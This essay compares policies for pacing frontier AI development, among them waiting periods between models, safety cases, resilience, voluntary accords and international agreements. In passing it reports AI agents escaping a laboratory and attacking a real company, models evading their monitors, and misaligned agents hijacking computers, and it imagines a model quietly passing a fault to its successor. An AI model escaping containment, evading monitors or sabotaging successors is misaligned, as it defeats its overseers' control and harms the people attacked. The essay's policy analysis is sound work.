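If AI made research four times as fast, so that a new model took 30 days instead of 120, a 90-day wait would bring the company back to three models a year. With that wait, it could never produce more than about four a year, however fast its research became.

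A company can get around this in three ways. It can keep working with its older models while it waits, make each new model a larger advance so that it needs fewer generations to make the same progress, or describe a big advance as several small ones, none of them "significantly more capable". Amodei would probably allow narrow exceptions for safety and security work, but a company could interpret those broadly, since research on making a model reliable often also makes it more useful.

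Anthropic has begun with a wait of only 14 days. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the company may lengthen it, and that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. But two weeks is too short to learn much about how a new model behaves. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks even Amodei's longer periods are "too fast", and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace.

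Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. During the delay it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a benefit, although the number doesn't show how serious the issues were. But the delay is short. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, a company moving at twice its old pace would still make almost 1.8 years of progress in a year.

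In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A 90-day wait can't provide a year or two unless it applies to many models in a row, so most of the extra time would have to come from an agency that blocks models.

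OpenAI's proposal of the same day rests on two principles: limits that can loosen over time, and adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

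OpenAI already writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that a training run is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable. Sam Altman described this in a September post, which The Free Press Journal covered in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and that companies need not wait for legislation before they begin. A safety case is more useful if someone who doesn't work for the company can reject it.

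The policy of a controlled pace relies most on proportionality and early warning, because it restricts development according to the danger measured. It assumes that safety research can catch up if given more time, and that people will recognize danger in advance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project reject the second assumption. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

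Supporters can reply that an agency could treat an uninformative test as an alarm and refuse approval. This answers the objection, but it also brings the policy close to prohibition until good tests exist.

If models were still evading their monitors as often after a year of slower development, people who favour pacing should accept that extra time alone isn't working and support a halt. Amodei's promise to stop would be more convincing if he named a result like that. In his review of the essay, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be safe or how he would find out if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, since fear of authoritarian states would be no reason to reject it.

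### Resilience and rules for demonstrated harms

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the other camps have misjudged how AI will change the world. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower changes in how hospitals, firms and governments work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads similarly, people will have time to see harms and respond.

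They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system still needs access to money, machines or networks to do great damage, and people can limit that access. Defences therefore shouldn't depend on one company aligning one model perfectly. Better email security, for example, will help against convincing fraudulent emails regardless of who built the AI system that wrote them.

They call their policy resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. It includes stronger cybersecurity, more technical experts in government, incident reporting, and research to reduce uncertainty. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and one failure could affect everybody. Their policy gives priority to keeping restrictions no heavier than necessary.

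Recent events in Britain support at least part of this policy. Attackers used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, and the government took some services offline. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the country's cyber agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, but a country that neglects its defences while negotiating about superintelligence will suffer preventable harm.

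But a company can bypass the slow spread of technology by using AI to build AI. A model can write the code for its successor without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that experiments, chips and electricity still limit research, and that a more capable system in a laboratory still lacks power outside it. This is a good answer as long as the laboratory contains the system, but OpenAI's agents got out and attacked a real company.

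That attack also gives people who insist on demonstrated harm a reason to support regulating development. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) blame the way companies designed and ran their experiments for the summer's incidents, which included attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of research protocols like those biologists follow when handling dangerous viruses. Such rules would cost little and require no forecast about superintelligence.

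Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be seriously weakened if research by AI produced a series of much more capable models without the delays they expect, or if a system escaped and did lasting damage despite good defences. Waiting for the second kind of evidence is dangerous, so supporters of resilience should take the first seriously when it appears. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is some evidence against this view, but a single doubling is compatible with slow change in the wider economy.

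### No binding restraint

The Trump administration rejects binding limits on the pace of AI and has made winning a race with China a national priority. In September the president wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

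The administration has still restrained particular companies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The paper cites two legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. The administration's real objection is therefore to rules that would bind it as well as the companies.

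The best argument for its position is that the future is too uncertain for fixed rules. Officials can act quickly when they see a threat, as they did in June, while a law might make today's misunderstandings hard to correct and slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones. This assumes that officials would recognise the danger in time, that companies can control what they build, and that falling behind China is the greater risk. Officials who hold this view rank national advantage above all three principles, though they come closest to following the one that restrictions be no heavier than necessary.

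But winning the race doesn't help if the winner can't control what it has built. Supporters can answer that an American lead gives American companies room to slow down later. That would be reassuring if somebody had committed to using the lead this way, but without such a commitment, each company can always find a reason to stay a little further ahead.

Supporters should change their minds if a company that signed the accord broke it and faced no consequences, or if American models escaped again in ways the auditors had missed. They should also do so if China accepted inspections, because there would then be much less reason to fear that only America would slow down.

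Voters already want something stricter. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, would keep safety rules even if they slowed development, and that only 2 percent think AI is advancing too slowly. Legislation has stalled in Congress, but Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

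They will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 representatives. To override a presidential veto they need 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House would have to join them. Wiblin thinks that is unlikely at today's level of concern unless the sponsors weaken the rules until they are nearly useless.

### Rivals who do not stop

American laws would not bind Chinese developers. HotAir points to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November that ranks 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. It also points to a road map towards recursive self-improvement, written by 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering". One index is weak evidence of how close Chinese companies are to American ones, and thezvi thinks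 the American lead is larger than even Amodei claims.

How much of its lead a country loses by delaying depends on why its rival is close behind. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and delay by six. If Chinese companies do independent research, the lead shrinks to three months. But if they progress mainly by stealing American models or training on those models' answers (distillation), they will slow down when the Americans do. Faster American research would then help both sides. Better security and tighter export controls on chips, both of which Amodei supports, would help American companies keep more of their lead during a delay in either case.

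A rival's progress is therefore a strong objection to a long halt by one country, a weaker one to a 90-day wait, and no objection to protecting models from theft. An agreement between countries would remove much of the problem. In May 2023, OpenAI suggested that countries might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. It also wanted an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, to inspect any project above a certain size.

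Britain hopes for an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Its proposed compact would keep people in control of AI systems, require developers to be open about risks and incidents, let independent experts assess the systems, and make sure the public benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham admits the world can't wait that long to act. The four safeguards are closer to principles than to rules, so a country could sign without slowing its AI development at all.

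### Companies that write their own rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the head of the company that was winning that race should set the pace. A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down. HotAir adds that Anthropic has close ties to the small field of AI safety experts who would do the auditing.

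An interested party can still propose a good rule, so it helps to ask who would bear the burden. A waiting period would most burden the companies whose models do the most research, probably including Anthropic. Anthropic could easily afford a costly risk assessment, but a small company would struggle to, so it matters a great deal how large a company must be before the assessment is required.

A critic quoted by HotAir says that Anthropic's sample legislation would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, while the California and New York laws start at 10^26 and today's frontier models take about 10^27. If that is right, the legislation would cover companies using a hundredth of the computing power that frontier models take, even though Amodei writes that it should fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies.

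Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes the essay but accuses Anthropic of the opposite fault. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says that his five principles will be one of his top priorities and that states should be free to go further. Bullock proposes a fair test, in which someone writes the strong bill the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

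Evaluators who depend on a company for access may avoid offending it, and thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied. A government could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, and move them to a different company every year or two. It would also need staff who can judge their reports. AP reports that the American agency that Amodei would empower to block models has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

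The other policies are also vulnerable to capture. Under prohibition, companies would try to influence the scientists who decide whether a consensus exists. Under resilience, officials would rely on companies to report their own incidents. Without binding rules, a company can bargain directly with the White House, and the public may never learn what they agreed to.

### The developer's training run

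The developer that wants a model to do most of the research for its successor would get a different answer under each policy.

The October 2025 statement might not stop the run, because the directors could say they are building a research assistant, not a superintelligence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration comes closer, but it bans autonomous self-improvement, and the directors would point to the few dozen employees who approve the main steps. MIRI's agreement limits computing power, so it would stop the run because of its size alone. Inspectors wouldn't have to judge the directors' intentions or the model's abilities, which is the great practical advantage of such a limit. But it would also forbid a model of that size built only for medicine.

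Under Amodei's principles, the developer would first have to assess the risks, let outsiders test its current model and admit embedded evaluators. The agency could refuse permission. If it agreed, the developer could train the new model but would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to work on the successor. It could start the medical research earlier if the agency had approved the model for internal use. The wait would help if the employees spent it learning to follow the model's work, but it wouldn't require them to, so the agency should not end the wait until they understand that work. Anthropic's 14 days would be too short for this or for any test that follows a model's behaviour over several weeks. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer could begin freely until the industry had agreed on a first limit.

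Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would probably let the training go ahead. The developer would have to isolate the model, report incidents and give it no more access than its work required, while the government strengthened hospitals, banks and power grids against attack. If the model escaped, these measures might contain the damage. They would help less if the model stayed isolated and followed its instructions but passed a subtle fault to its successor, because nobody outside would see any harm to respond to.

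With no binding restraint, the directors would decide. If the developer had signed the accord, an auditor and a board committee would review its controls, but neither could legally stop the run. The president could step in, as he did with Anthropic in June, if officials learned about the run and thought it dangerous. The safety staff would have to persuade either their own directors, who fear losing to a rival, or a government that wants American companies to win.
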